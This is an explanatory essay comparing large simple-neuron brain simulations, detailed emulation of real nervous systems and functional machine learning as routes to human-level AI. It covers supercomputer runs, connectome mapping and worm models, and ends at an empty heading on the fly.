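# Biological fidelity, scale and the path to human-level artificial intelligence

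## What is being compared

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means a computer system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work a person can. Researchers disagree about how to build one, and much of the disagreement is about whether to copy the brain, how closely, and how much of it.

The disagreement matters in practice because money and skilled people are limited. They can be used to simulate more neurons, model each neuron in more biological detail, get a model to behave like a simple animal, or train a system to perform tasks without regard to how brains perform them. A more detailed model neuron takes more arithmetic to run, so fewer of them fit on the same computer, and the measurements that would justify the detail come from a limited number of specialised laboratories. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of attempts to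 reproduce brains on computers, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on that goal, and probably fewer than 5,000 even counting neighbouring fields. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) puts global spending on basic neuroscience over the past ten years at about $8 billion, and notes that Apple spent about 25 times as much on research and development over a similar period.

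Brain modelling and machine learning share many words because they have a common origin. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device, either on or off, and argued that networks of such cells could perform simple calculations. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting a "weight" on each connection between its units. Engineers kept improving such networks and calling them neural, but neuroscientists kept finding that real nervous systems look quite different. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) quotes the historian Matthew Cobb, who calls the 1943 scheme "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired.

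### Two senses of scale

Of the terms the two fields share, "scale" causes the most confusion. Brain modelers usually use it to mean simulation size, the number of neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) in a simulated network, whether or not the wiring follows a real brain. In machine learning it usually means training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

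A system can have a very large simulation size and use no training compute. Schons describes a test in which researchers ran a basic brain model of human size on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once). The links between the chips were the bottleneck, and one second of brain activity took two minutes to simulate. Such a run needs no training compute, because all the computation goes into advancing the network through time. A modeller can draw the connections from a statistical rule, fix their strengths, and run the simulation without giving the network a task. Schons mentions no training in this case.

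A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is the opposite case. Its developers start with random parameters, have it predict the next words in an enormous body of text, and correct the parameters after each error by backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes a vast amount of training compute. The simulation size is zero because the network's units do not represent cells. They are steps in a calculation, which the neuroscience student Mitchell Ostrow described to Quanta Magazine as "basically just linear algebra" plus some nonlinear operations.

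The claim that scale produces intelligence has two readings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, the gains that language models have made from more training don't show what a larger simulated network would do if it never learned anything. The distinction is slightly less clear in practice, because modellers often have to fit a brain model to recordings of neural activity before they run it. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the resources needed for this fitting vary so much that they gave no general estimate.

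Real nervous systems supply the natural yardsticks for simulation size:

| Animal | Neurons | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 460 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200 |

The worm and mouse figures come from Schons. The fly figure of 140,000 is implied by his estimate that a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, though his chart gives a rounder 100,000. The human figure comes from Quanta Magazine, which also gives 100 trillion connections. The table is not a ranking of intelligence. An elephant has an estimated 257 billion neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, three times as many as a person.

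### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A typical neuron has three working parts. The dendrites are branches that collect signals from other neurons. The soma, or cell body, combines these signals. The axon is a long fibre that carries the result to other cells, often more than 10,000 of them in the vertebrate cortex. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a standard textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, compares the three parts to an input device, a processor and an output device.

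Most synapses carry signals across a tiny gap chemically. The sending neuron releases molecules called neurotransmitters, which open channels in the receiving neuron's membrane, and ions flow in and change its voltage. Excitatory synapses raise the voltage and inhibitory ones lower it. A single excitatory input adds only about 1 millivolt, while the firing threshold is 20 to 30 millivolts above the resting level, so some 20 to 50 inputs must arrive within a short window. When they do, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds and travels down the axon.

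All the spikes of a given neuron look much alike, so the information lies in their number and timing. In Quanta Magazine, Cobb gives the example of a maggot neuron that fires faster the further the animal's body stretches. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, but it signals only the stretch. In the worm, however, only a few neurons seem to spike at all, and the motor neurons are thought to rely mostly on smoothly graded voltages, so a "neuron" in the first row of the table is not quite the same unit as a neuron in the last.

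A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually down to single synapses. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. The images show the wiring well but very little of the molecules that decide how strong a connection is or how readily a cell fires, so a modeller with a perfect connectome would still need to get many parameters from other sources.

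The wiring also changes. A brain learns through changes in its synapses and neurons, which are together called plasticity. The psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out in 1949 that pathways strengthen with use and weaken without it, and later rules made the idea precise. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, for instance, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. Other changes fade within seconds, and over longer periods neurons grow new connections and prune old ones. A simulated network without any of these changes can react to inputs but cannot learn from them.

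### From point neurons to molecules

Biological fidelity is how closely a model's parts and internal dynamics match those of a real nervous system, and it is meaningful only at a stated level of detail. For single neurons, these levels can be ordered from least to most detailed.

On a low rung stands the point neuron, which has no shape. It sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. The usual version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and it rests on a simple electrical picture: the cell membrane stores charge, as a capacitor does, and lets it seep away, as a resistor does. The input current must either charge the membrane or leak through it, and from that one obtains the equation that *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, in *Neuronal Dynamics*, gives:

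$$\tau_m \frac{du}{dt} = -[u(t) - u_{\text{rest}}] + R\,I(t)$$

Here $u(t)$ is the voltage across the membrane at time $t$, and $du/dt$ is how fast it is changing. The resting voltage $u_{\text{rest}}$ is where the cell settles if nothing disturbs it. The term in brackets is the distance from rest, and the minus sign in front of it means that this term pulls the voltage back towards rest, which is the leak. $I(t)$ is the current coming in from synapses or an experimenter's electrode, and the membrane's resistance $R$ converts it into a voltage. The time constant $\tau_m$ (the resistance times the membrane's capacity to hold charge) sets how quickly the voltage responds and is around 10 milliseconds in a typical neuron.

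The equation alone never produces a spike, so the model needs a rule. When the voltage $u$ reaches a threshold $\vartheta$, the computer records a spike at that instant, resets $u$ to a value below the threshold, and resumes solving the equation.

Timing matters because, with no further input, a 1-millivolt rise in voltage shrinks to about 0.37 millivolts after one time constant, so inputs that arrive too far apart never add up to the threshold. A steady current $I_0$ drives the voltage towards $u_{\text{rest}} + R\,I_0$, and if that level is below the threshold, the neuron never fires.

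Modellers like this neuron because simulating it takes little computation. *SuperNeuroMAT* (2026), a paper on software for simulating spiking networks, still lists it among the most widely used models, but notes that it cannot fire in bursts, resonate (respond best to inputs at a preferred frequency), or reproduce the detailed shape of a spike. The Izhikevich model can produce bursts and several other firing patterns using a second variable and four adjustable parameters, though these parameters do not correspond to measurable properties of a membrane. The Hodgkin–Huxley model represents the sodium and potassium channels that generate the spike, with equations that its creators derived from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. The spike emerges from the behaviour of these channels, so the model does not need a built-in threshold.

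All of these can still treat the cell as a single point. A multi-compartment model divides it into segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, with current flowing between neighboring segments. This lets a branch of a dendrite produce a local spike, which a point neuron can't do. Some models have thousands of segments, but Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five are enough in many situations.

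Molecular dynamics simulates individual atoms, so it works at the smallest scale and requires the most computation. Even on powerful hardware, these simulations cover at most a few microseconds, while an ion channel may take milliseconds or seconds to perform its function. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is unrealistic at present to emulate even one neuron this way for any useful length of time. They expect molecular models to help indirectly, by supplying numbers for coarser models.

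The ladder covers only single cells, but fidelity has other dimensions. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models separately on their wiring, the share of the brain's neurons they include, their variety of cell types, their plasticity, their time resolution, and their treatment of neuromodulators, the slower chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave. A model with a real connectome and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons does well on wiring but poorly on cells, while one with detailed neurons and guessed connections does the opposite. Calling either model "more realistic" is therefore uninformative unless the dimension is specified.

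### Emulation and simulation

An emulation is a model that produces a brain's outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. The distinction between emulation and simulation goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the roadmap that set the field's research programme. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt a strict form of it, in which a simulation matches the brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing the dynamics behind them. Their use of "simulation" excludes emulations and includes language models. In the sections below, "brain simulation" means any computer run of a network of model neurons, whether or not it copies a particular brain. This includes emulations but not language models.

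Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions well enough to convince a reader. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely generate a plausible but made-up answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model falls short because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

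This thought experiment is about copying a particular person, which human-level AI does not require. A system that knows nothing of anyone's childhood could still do a person's work. Whether a model that matches outputs will fail on unfamiliar problems may depend on how much data it learned from, and current language models learn from much more than a diary. A model can also be an emulation and still score badly on faithfulness, which Zanichelli and colleagues treat as a separate measure of how well the model's predictions agree with the living brain.

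### The four positions

Those who put simulation size first want to run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, even if the neurons are simple, because they suspect that some abilities appear only at that size. Those who put fidelity first want to copy a real nervous system in detail, starting with small animals, because they doubt that anyone can predict which details can be left out. A third group wants to start by matching the behaviour of a simple animal in a closed loop, where the model's outputs move a body and the movement changes the model's next inputs. In functional machine learning, researchers train systems to perform tasks without requiring their parts to resemble a brain's. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that transformers, the design behind today's language models, owe little to neuroscience and lack even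 internal dynamics or a sense of time.

Advocates of the different routes disagree about how much biological detail intelligence needs. If a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron captures everything that matters, years of work on dendrites and ion channels do not help for this purpose, but if it misses something important, a costly human-scale network of 86 billion such neurons may produce only noise. They also disagree about what lifelike behaviour proves. A model can walk like a fly for reasons unrelated to the fly's brain, which would defeat a claim of emulation but may not matter to someone who only wants the walking. Finally, they disagree about how many years of measurement and computing each route still requires, and whether another route will reach human-level AI first.

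## The case for simulating human-sized networks

Markus Diesmann, a neurophysicist at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, has been running large networks of simple neurons on supercomputers for more than a decade. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann quotes him as telling New Scientist, "We know now that large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones." "Large" here refers to the size of the simulation, not the amount of training compute.

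### What a small network leaves out

The best argument for simulating large networks is that small ones leave out many of a neuron's inputs. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, gets only about half of its inputs from its own neighbourhood and the rest from further away, according to Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*. A simulation of one small patch of cortex has to replace the distant inputs, usually with random noise or a constant current. It also leaves out the feedback the patch would get when its output travels through other areas and comes back changed. Many cognitive tasks need several areas working together, so a model of one patch can't show how the brain does them.

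Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018) warn in *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* that saving computation by keeping all the areas but putting fewer neurons in each fails once researchers care whether pairs of neurons fire together. As a rough illustration, suppose each neuron receives 10,000 inputs at random. In a network of 100,000 neurons, any two share about 1,000 inputs on average, so they will tend to fire together because the network is small. In a network of 10 billion, they share almost none. The contrast is weaker in living tissue, where neighbouring neurons share inputs whatever the size of the brain. Giving each simulated neuron fewer inputs would reduce the overlap, but each input would then have to be stronger, which also changes the activity.

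Comparisons between mammals also suggest that larger networks could be more capable. Richard Granger, who runs a brain-engineering laboratory at Dartmouth, observed in IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) that big-brained mammals can do things far beyond small-brained ones, with no sign of severely diminishing returns. But larger animal brains also have wiring shaped by evolution and a lifetime of learning, which adding neurons to a simulated network does not provide.

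The last argument is that researchers should start writing simulation software before they have a complete wiring map, because otherwise they would have to spend years developing it afterwards. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, explained in Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain* that his team writes software as if the missing data already existed, using placeholders. That is reasonable if the software takes as long to develop as the data take to collect. The project that adapted the Jülich group's program, NEST, to one Japanese supercomputer started in 2008, and Kunkel and colleagues published its concluding paper six years later.

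### How a run works

Kunkel and colleagues used a typical test network. The program first creates the neurons and assigns them to the processors in turn, so that each processor has a similar amount of work. It then connects them by a statistical rule, because nobody has a synapse-level map of the human cortex. Every neuron receives 11,250 connections, 9,000 from excitatory neurons and 2,250 from inhibitory ones, with the source neurons picked at random from the whole network. Each processor stores the connections that end on its own neurons.

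The sending processor also needs a record of where its spikes should go. The Jülich group and Italian partners found a way to provide this without the processors exchanging messages (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*). The sending and receiving processors start a random-number generator from the same seed, so both draw the same list of connections. This and other changes cut the time needed to build a model of the macaque's visual areas from 686 seconds to 55, which matters to researchers who have to rebuild a model many times while adjusting it.

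Once the simulation starts, each processor in Kunkel and colleagues' network updates its neurons' voltages every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time and records which neurons have reached the firing threshold. The processors exchange spikes every 1.5 milliseconds. They can wait that long because a spike in this model takes 1.5 milliseconds to reach its targets. The message only has to identify the neuron that fired, since all spikes are alike. The receiving processor looks up which of its neurons receive input from that neuron and adjusts their inputs. One second of simulated time takes 10,000 steps and nearly 700 exchanges.

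Assigning neurons to processors in rotation ignores anatomy, and some structures can be divided in a better way. The cerebellum is built in layered sheets, so in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) divided it into tiles and gave each processor one tile.

### Why memory and communication are the limits

Jordan and colleagues put the human cortex at about 10 billion neurons with about 10,000 incoming connections each, which makes 100 trillion synapses. If the program stores just two numbers for each synapse, at 8 bytes per number, the total is

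$$10^{14} \text{ synapses} \times 16 \text{ bytes} = 1.6 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes} = 1.6 \text{ petabytes}$$

The K computer, the Japanese machine for which the Jülich group adapted its code, had 1.38 petabytes of main memory, which was too little to hold even the bare numbers for the synapses. The neurons need far less memory than the synapses, because each neuron has thousands of them.

In practice a synapse needs more than 16 bytes. In the group's record run on the K computer in 2013, each synapse took 24 bytes, according to Quartz. At that size, 100 trillion synapses would need 2.4 petabytes. The run had 10.4 trillion synapses, so their data came to about 250 terabytes, less than a fifth of the machine's memory. Yet Diesmann told R&D World that simulating about 1 percent of the brain's neurons takes the entire main memory of a computer of this class. Bookkeeping probably accounts for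 much of the difference. Kunkel and colleagues found that in an earlier version of their program, the lists used to locate synapses had come to take up more memory than anything else. One of their changes to the data structures removed 8 bytes from every synapse, which would save 800 terabytes over 100 trillion synapses.

Communication is hard for a related reason. In many physical simulations, each region affects only the regions next to it, so a processor exchanges data mainly with a few neighbours. A brain's long-range connections rule this out. If a neuron's 10,000 targets are scattered at random over the K computer's 82,944 processors, almost nine out of ten processors contain none of them. If the program sends every spike to every processor, most of the spikes a processor receives are useless to it. But almost any two processors will need to exchange spikes eventually, so the program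 can't cut the links between them.

The messages are also tiny. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator developed at Sun Yat-sen University in China whose messages averaged 357 bytes. A supercomputer's network links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. The simulator therefore bundles spikes heading the same way and sends those with long delays early, while the processors are busy with other work. The whole simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication routines.

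Figures in the same paper imply that arithmetic speed matters little. The 18,432 nodes (separate computers within the machine) that Feng and colleagues used have a combined peak of about 2,200 petaFLOP/s, but the simulation sustained 24.44, or about 1 percent. Most of the processors' capacity goes unused while they wait for data. A chip that did arithmetic twice as fast, with the same memory and network, would do little to speed up a run like this.

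### The record so far

The table lists the main runs. "Slowdown" is the number of seconds of computing it took to simulate one second of brain activity, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM "cat-scale" (2009) | near a cat's | near a cat's | point neurons | Blue Gene, 147,456 processors | large |
| K computer (2013) | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | leaky integrate-and-fire | K computer, 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
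| Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point neurons | 14,012 GPUs | about 120 |
| Fugaku mouse cortex (2025) | about 9 million | 26 billion | multi-compartment | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | – |
| Jülich, macaque visual areas (2025) | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | point neurons | 32 GPUs | about 15 |
| Jülich, random network (2025) | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | point neurons | Leonardo, 1,024 GPUs | – |
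| Jülich, projection for JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | point neurons | not run | not run |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | leaky integrate-and-fire | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | – |

The K computer's slowdown is based on Quartz's report that simulating one second took 40 minutes. The Digital Brain's slowdown comes from a human-sized GPU run that Schons describes, which is evidently the same simulation. Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computing for CerebroSim but don't say how much brain time it simulated, so its slowdown can't be calculated.

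The JUPITER row is an extrapolation by Golosio and colleagues, though news coverage has presented it as a demonstrated result. Tangermann writes that the Jülich team had shown that a network matching the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, could run on JUPITER, Europe's exascale supercomputer (one that can do at least a billion billion operations per second). That is 87 times as many neurons as in the largest network the team ran, which had 230 million. They ran it on an Italian machine called Leonardo, whose operators did not allow bigger jobs. To estimate what larger machines could do, they had four processors each build their share of a huge network as though thousands of others were building the rest, and measured the memory and time this took. No neurons fired in these tests, so they did not measure how fast such a network would run.

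CerebroSim ran at full human size, if the manuscript is accurate. Of its 86 billion neurons, 16 billion are in the cortex, and the rest are in the cerebellum and other structures beneath it. In Dice Insights' *Supercomputer Launches World's Largest Neuronal Network Simulation* (2013), Diesmann predicted that exascale computers would make it possible to simulate a whole brain at the level of single neurons and synapses, and he hoped to have such computers within a decade. His forecast has turned out to be roughly right about size.

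However, matching the human brain's number of neurons has not been enough to produce human-level intelligence. IBM simulated 530 billion neurons in 2012, about six times as many as a person has, and National Geographic's *Will We Ever Simulate the Brain* mentions an earlier model with 100 billion that Eugene Izhikevich helped build. The Fugaku run used nearly eight times as many nodes as CerebroSim to simulate almost 10,000 times fewer neurons, because it modelled each cell's branches. The machines differ too much for an exact comparison, but modelling neurons in more detail clearly takes much more computing power.

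### The dispute over the cat

Researchers were already quarrelling publicly in 2009 over what should count as simulating a brain. That November Dharmendra Modha, a computer scientist at IBM, presented a simulation with about as many neurons and synapses as a cat's brain, and it won the Gordon Bell prize for high-performance computing. A few days later Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, with copies to reporters, calling the claim a scam and the work "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation". Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* reprints part of the letter. Markram and IBM had been partners since 2005, when the company supplied the supercomputer for his own project.

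Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* describes Modha's neurons as cell bodies with simplified spikes, joined by simplified synapses. Markram's neurons had full branching dendrites and a range of ion channels, and were based on his laboratory's measurements of the electrical behaviour of real cells. Markram wanted the parts of his model to behave like real ones, while Modha wanted realistic numbers of neurons and synapses. The American military's research agency funded Modha's work because it wanted electronics inspired by the brain, and for that purpose it was useful to learn how to spread such a large network over so many processors. An engineer on a competing team told IEEE Spectrum that he was impressed by how evenly IBM had distributed the load, to within 0.3 percent.

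Markram was right that Modha's model was not a cat brain. Modha didn't really dispute this, and he kept telling journalists that it was a "cat-scale simulation". But the letter was awkward for Markram, who had himself promised a human brain within ten years. Terrence Sejnowski, another neuroscientist, pointed out in Scientific American's *Artificial Brains Are Imminent Not* that neither program had senses or any way to move, and that the activity in both resembled a brain asleep or having a seizure. Markram's extra detail had not yet produced any behaviour that Modha's model lacked.

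Modha forecast that the largest supercomputer would simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019. The Digital Brain reached human size in 2024, but ran about 120 times slower than real time.

### What the networks did

The later runs have also mostly produced patterns of spontaneous firing. The K computer's network was wired at random. The researchers wanted to test how well the machine performed and did not expect to learn anything about the brain. The macaque model settles into irregular activity like that of a lightly anaesthetised monkey at rest. Feng and colleagues ran CerebroSim in a normal and an epileptic condition. Their spike plots, which cover 5,638 of its 86 billion neurons, are steady in the normal condition and more clustered in the epileptic one. Members of the Fugaku team told SciTechDaily that researchers could use their mouse cortex to follow how seizures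 spread, and called the run a technical milestone.

The K, Jülich and CerebroSim runs gave their networks no task. The networks also relied partly on outside input, although the best argument for size was that a large enough model would generate all its own. Every neuron in the test network of Kunkel and colleagues receives about 21,000 random background spikes per second from outside, and CerebroSim also adds random background input.

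Learning has become rarer as the simulated networks have grown. In the K computer's test network, the synapses between excitatory neurons followed spike-timing-dependent plasticity, so their strengths could change during a run, but the input was random and there was nothing to learn. Golosio and colleagues kept the strengths of these synapses fixed in their version. They note that the Digital Brain does not store information on individual synapses, so it has nowhere to record how learning changes each one. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because they think the biological evidence is still too limited to set its parameters across a whole brain.

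Markram told Live Science that a finished brain model would still have to be taught to sense, act and make decisions, and that it would learn in slow motion. One year of experience would take about 120 years of computing at the Digital Brain's speed, and 2,400 years at the K computer's. Speed may be a worse problem than size for anyone who hopes to reach human-level AI this way, because even 120 times slower than real time is too slow for a network that has to learn from years of experience.

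So the runs support Diesmann's remark only in a weak sense. Neurons' firing is correlated differently in large networks than in small ones, and a scientist studying those correlations needs the large ones. The claim that new abilities appear at human size is a different one, and a fair test of it would involve giving networks of several sizes the same task and the same chance to learn.

### The size of a brain, or a brain

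Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex raised the main objection when he told New Scientist that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". He works in the field himself and helped write one of the standard programs for running such networks on GPUs.

Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist known for his work on connectomes, made the longer case in the book excerpt that Scientific American printed with Markram's letter. Anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and announce that the result is like a brain, he wrote, and he asked for proof. He found no well-defined standard of success in either man's project, so he saw no way to tell whether they were getting closer. Seung thought Markram's model neurons were good, but he argued that the simulation would still be wrong if the wiring between them was wrong. The project assumed that a synapse forms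 with some fixed probability wherever two cells touch. Researchers had already found exceptions to that rule, and Seung expected many more.

More recent work hasn't really answered the first complaint. Golosio and colleagues checked their new program by comparing its firing rates, the irregularity of its spikes and the correlations between its neurons with those of the previous version. That is the right test for software, but it can't show that either version resembles a monkey's brain. Feng and colleagues acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and the signals that brain scanners record, which they regard as a promising direction for research.

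The simulators reply, in part, that they never claimed so much. IBM's researchers said their 2012 run was not a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain, and Diesmann told Quartz that nobody knows which level of description is correct. They also see the random wiring as a placeholder. CerebroSim already takes the broad pattern of connections between regions from brain scans, and Golosio and colleagues say one of their next steps is to load complete connectomes from a file. Seung himself granted that Markram could add a connectome later.

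This reply is sound for software that stores its synapses, but weaker for CerebroSim. To save memory, CerebroSim can regenerate a neuron's connections from a random seed each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them. In simulations of a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 percent of its previous level. But regeneration works only if a rule produced the connections and nothing has changed them since. The simulator would have to store a measured connectome and any synapses changed by learning, which at human scale would again take petabytes.

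## The case for copying a real nervous system in detail

The simplest argument for putting biological fidelity first is that the human brain already does what human-level AI is supposed to do, so a good enough copy of one ought to do it too. Nobody knows which features of a brain make it intelligent. A modeller who reproduces the number of neurons but leaves the wiring to chance may therefore leave out features that matter, and copying the wiring and the cells as well makes that less likely. Nobody can copy everything, though, so the argument depends on how much detail is enough.

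### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom based their 2008 roadmap on the idea that copying a brain takes much less understanding than designing one. A modeller needs a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which its state changes, but does not need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. Suppose, to adapt one of their examples, that the brain ties the features of an object together by making neurons fire in rhythm, and that the rhythm arises from ordinary properties of the cells. A correct model of the cells will then produce the rhythm even if the programmers do not know about it.

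Advocates of copying a nervous system accept that researchers still need some theory. They have to recognise which data are relevant and know enough about what brains do to test whether the copy does the same. But this requires far less understanding than knowing how a brain produces thought.

Their formal version of the distinction between emulation and simulation shows exactly what has to match. Let $x(t)$ be the state of the brain at time $t$, $I(t)$ its inputs and $O(t)$ its outputs:

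$$x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

The rule $f$ updates the brain's state, and the rule $g$ turns that state into behaviour. A computer model has its own state and its own rules, $F$ and $G$. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the model simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if $F$ is the same rule as $f$, apart from a relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with a tiny difference at the start growing until two runs have nothing in common. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the original might have done whatever the copy does.

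They also list what has to be true for the plan to work. Any brain activity that affects behaviour must be computable. The parts and their interactions must be enough to produce the whole. Scientists must be able to understand the parts well enough to model them, and engineers must be able to build a computer that runs the result. Copying the brain and some of the body must be enough. A copy that only has to do a person's job needs no strong assumption about consciousness.

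The most important assumption is what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, the finer detail stops mattering. Someone copying a computer can track its bits and ignore the electric currents underneath, because small variations in current don't change the logic. Turbulent water has no such level, because small eddies keep altering the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has none either. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants put the level somewhere between spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of a cell, which is a wide range.

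Human-level AI needs only an emulation that meets the roadmap's "species generic" success criterion, meaning it shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as a person does. The emulation doesn't have to meet the stricter criterion of reproducing one individual with most of that person's memories and skills, though someone would have to teach an emulation that lacked them.

### From a living brain to a running model

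Researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can in a living animal, because mapping the brain destroys it. They usually use calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens as a neuron becomes active. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this can follow tens of thousands of neurons in a fly and about a million in the cortex of a mouse. But it often takes only 1 to 30 images per second, which is too slow to detect individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes can detect the spikes, but only from a few hundred to a few thousand cells. Researchers can also make chosen neurons sensitive to light, switch them on or off with a flash, and watch which others respond. This technique, called optogenetics, can show that one neuron affects another, directly or indirectly, which recordings alone may not show because neurons that fire together may only share an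 input.

The researchers then fix the brain chemically, slice it and image it. The roadmap's workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, which electron microscopes can achieve, because the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres across. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells, so that a light microscope can follow the connections. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the swelling at up to twenty times. Expansion microscopy also preserves labels on particular proteins.

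Next, software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct the tracing. A false break in an axon removes all the connections beyond it, and a false join gives one cell the connections of another. John White's team took fifteen years to make the first complete map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was inadequate, so they traced the cells by hand on printed images with coloured pens. Software now does most of this work, but large mammalian neurons remain difficult to trace. The largest sample of human cortex imaged at this resolution is a cubic millimetre with about 16,000 identified cells. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully corrected 104 of its neurons.

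The modeller then has to infer the sign and strength of each synapse, which the map doesn't give. Fly researchers infer the sign by predicting which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and they assume that the strength of the connection between two cells is proportional to the number of synapses. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded the responses of others to measure how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring would suggest, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside synapses.

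The modeller fits the parameters that are still unknown by adjusting them until the model's activity matches recordings from the living animal, and keeps some recordings back to test the model. Several different settings may fit equally well, which is another reason to want data from optogenetics.

Finally, researchers connect the network to a simulated body in a closed loop and compare the body's movement with the real animal's. To test the body itself, the roadmap proposes connecting a real animal's nervous system to it and checking whether the animal notices that the body is simulated.

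According to Asimov Press, an emulation should include at least the wiring, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, neural activity that depends on all of these, and plasticity. No existing model includes all of these components.

### The worm

Nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, though it looks like the easiest animal to copy. Its 302 neurons are laid out in nearly the same way in every individual, and its wiring diagram has been available for forty years. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that a human brain, with 86 billion neurons, could be emulated.

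OpenWorm, an open-source project that started in 2011, is the best-known attempt to copy a real nervous system in detail, in this case a worm's. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the project's progress after seven years. One program models the nervous system and can use anything from integrate-and-fire neurons to multi-compartment ones with ion channels. Another represents the body as particles that obey the physics of fluids, lined with muscle cells that contract when they receive a signal. The simulated worm could crawl, but its crawling revealed little about the wiring, because the team set the neurons' voltages by hand and calculated the muscles' response from those. Signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so the neurons got no feedback when the body bent. Laboratories had made electrical recordings of only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so the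 team borrowed figures from similar channels in other species.

In December 2024 Zhao and colleagues published a more integrated model, BAAIWorm. In *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the National Biomedical Imaging Center says it simulates the interactions between brain, body and environment. This model runs in a closed loop. Zanichelli and colleagues say it integrates sensory signals in a basic way and crawls in a realistic zigzag. BAAIWorm covers a small part of what a worm's 302 neurons do, since a living worm can also learn which smells go with food, find its preferred temperature, sleep, and change its search pattern when food runs out.

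Zanichelli and colleagues blame the slow progress on missing data. Researchers did not use optogenetics in the worm until 2005, and its neurons are hard to track under a microscope because the animal keeps bending. In one of the larger datasets, researchers recorded about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 moving worms, for 16 minutes at a time and at 1.7 images per second. Missing data is a fair explanation of why the early projects fell short, but it could excuse every failure until the data arrive. The worm will not be a proper test of the argument for copying until researchers have recorded nearly all of its neurons and stimulated them one by one.

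### The fly

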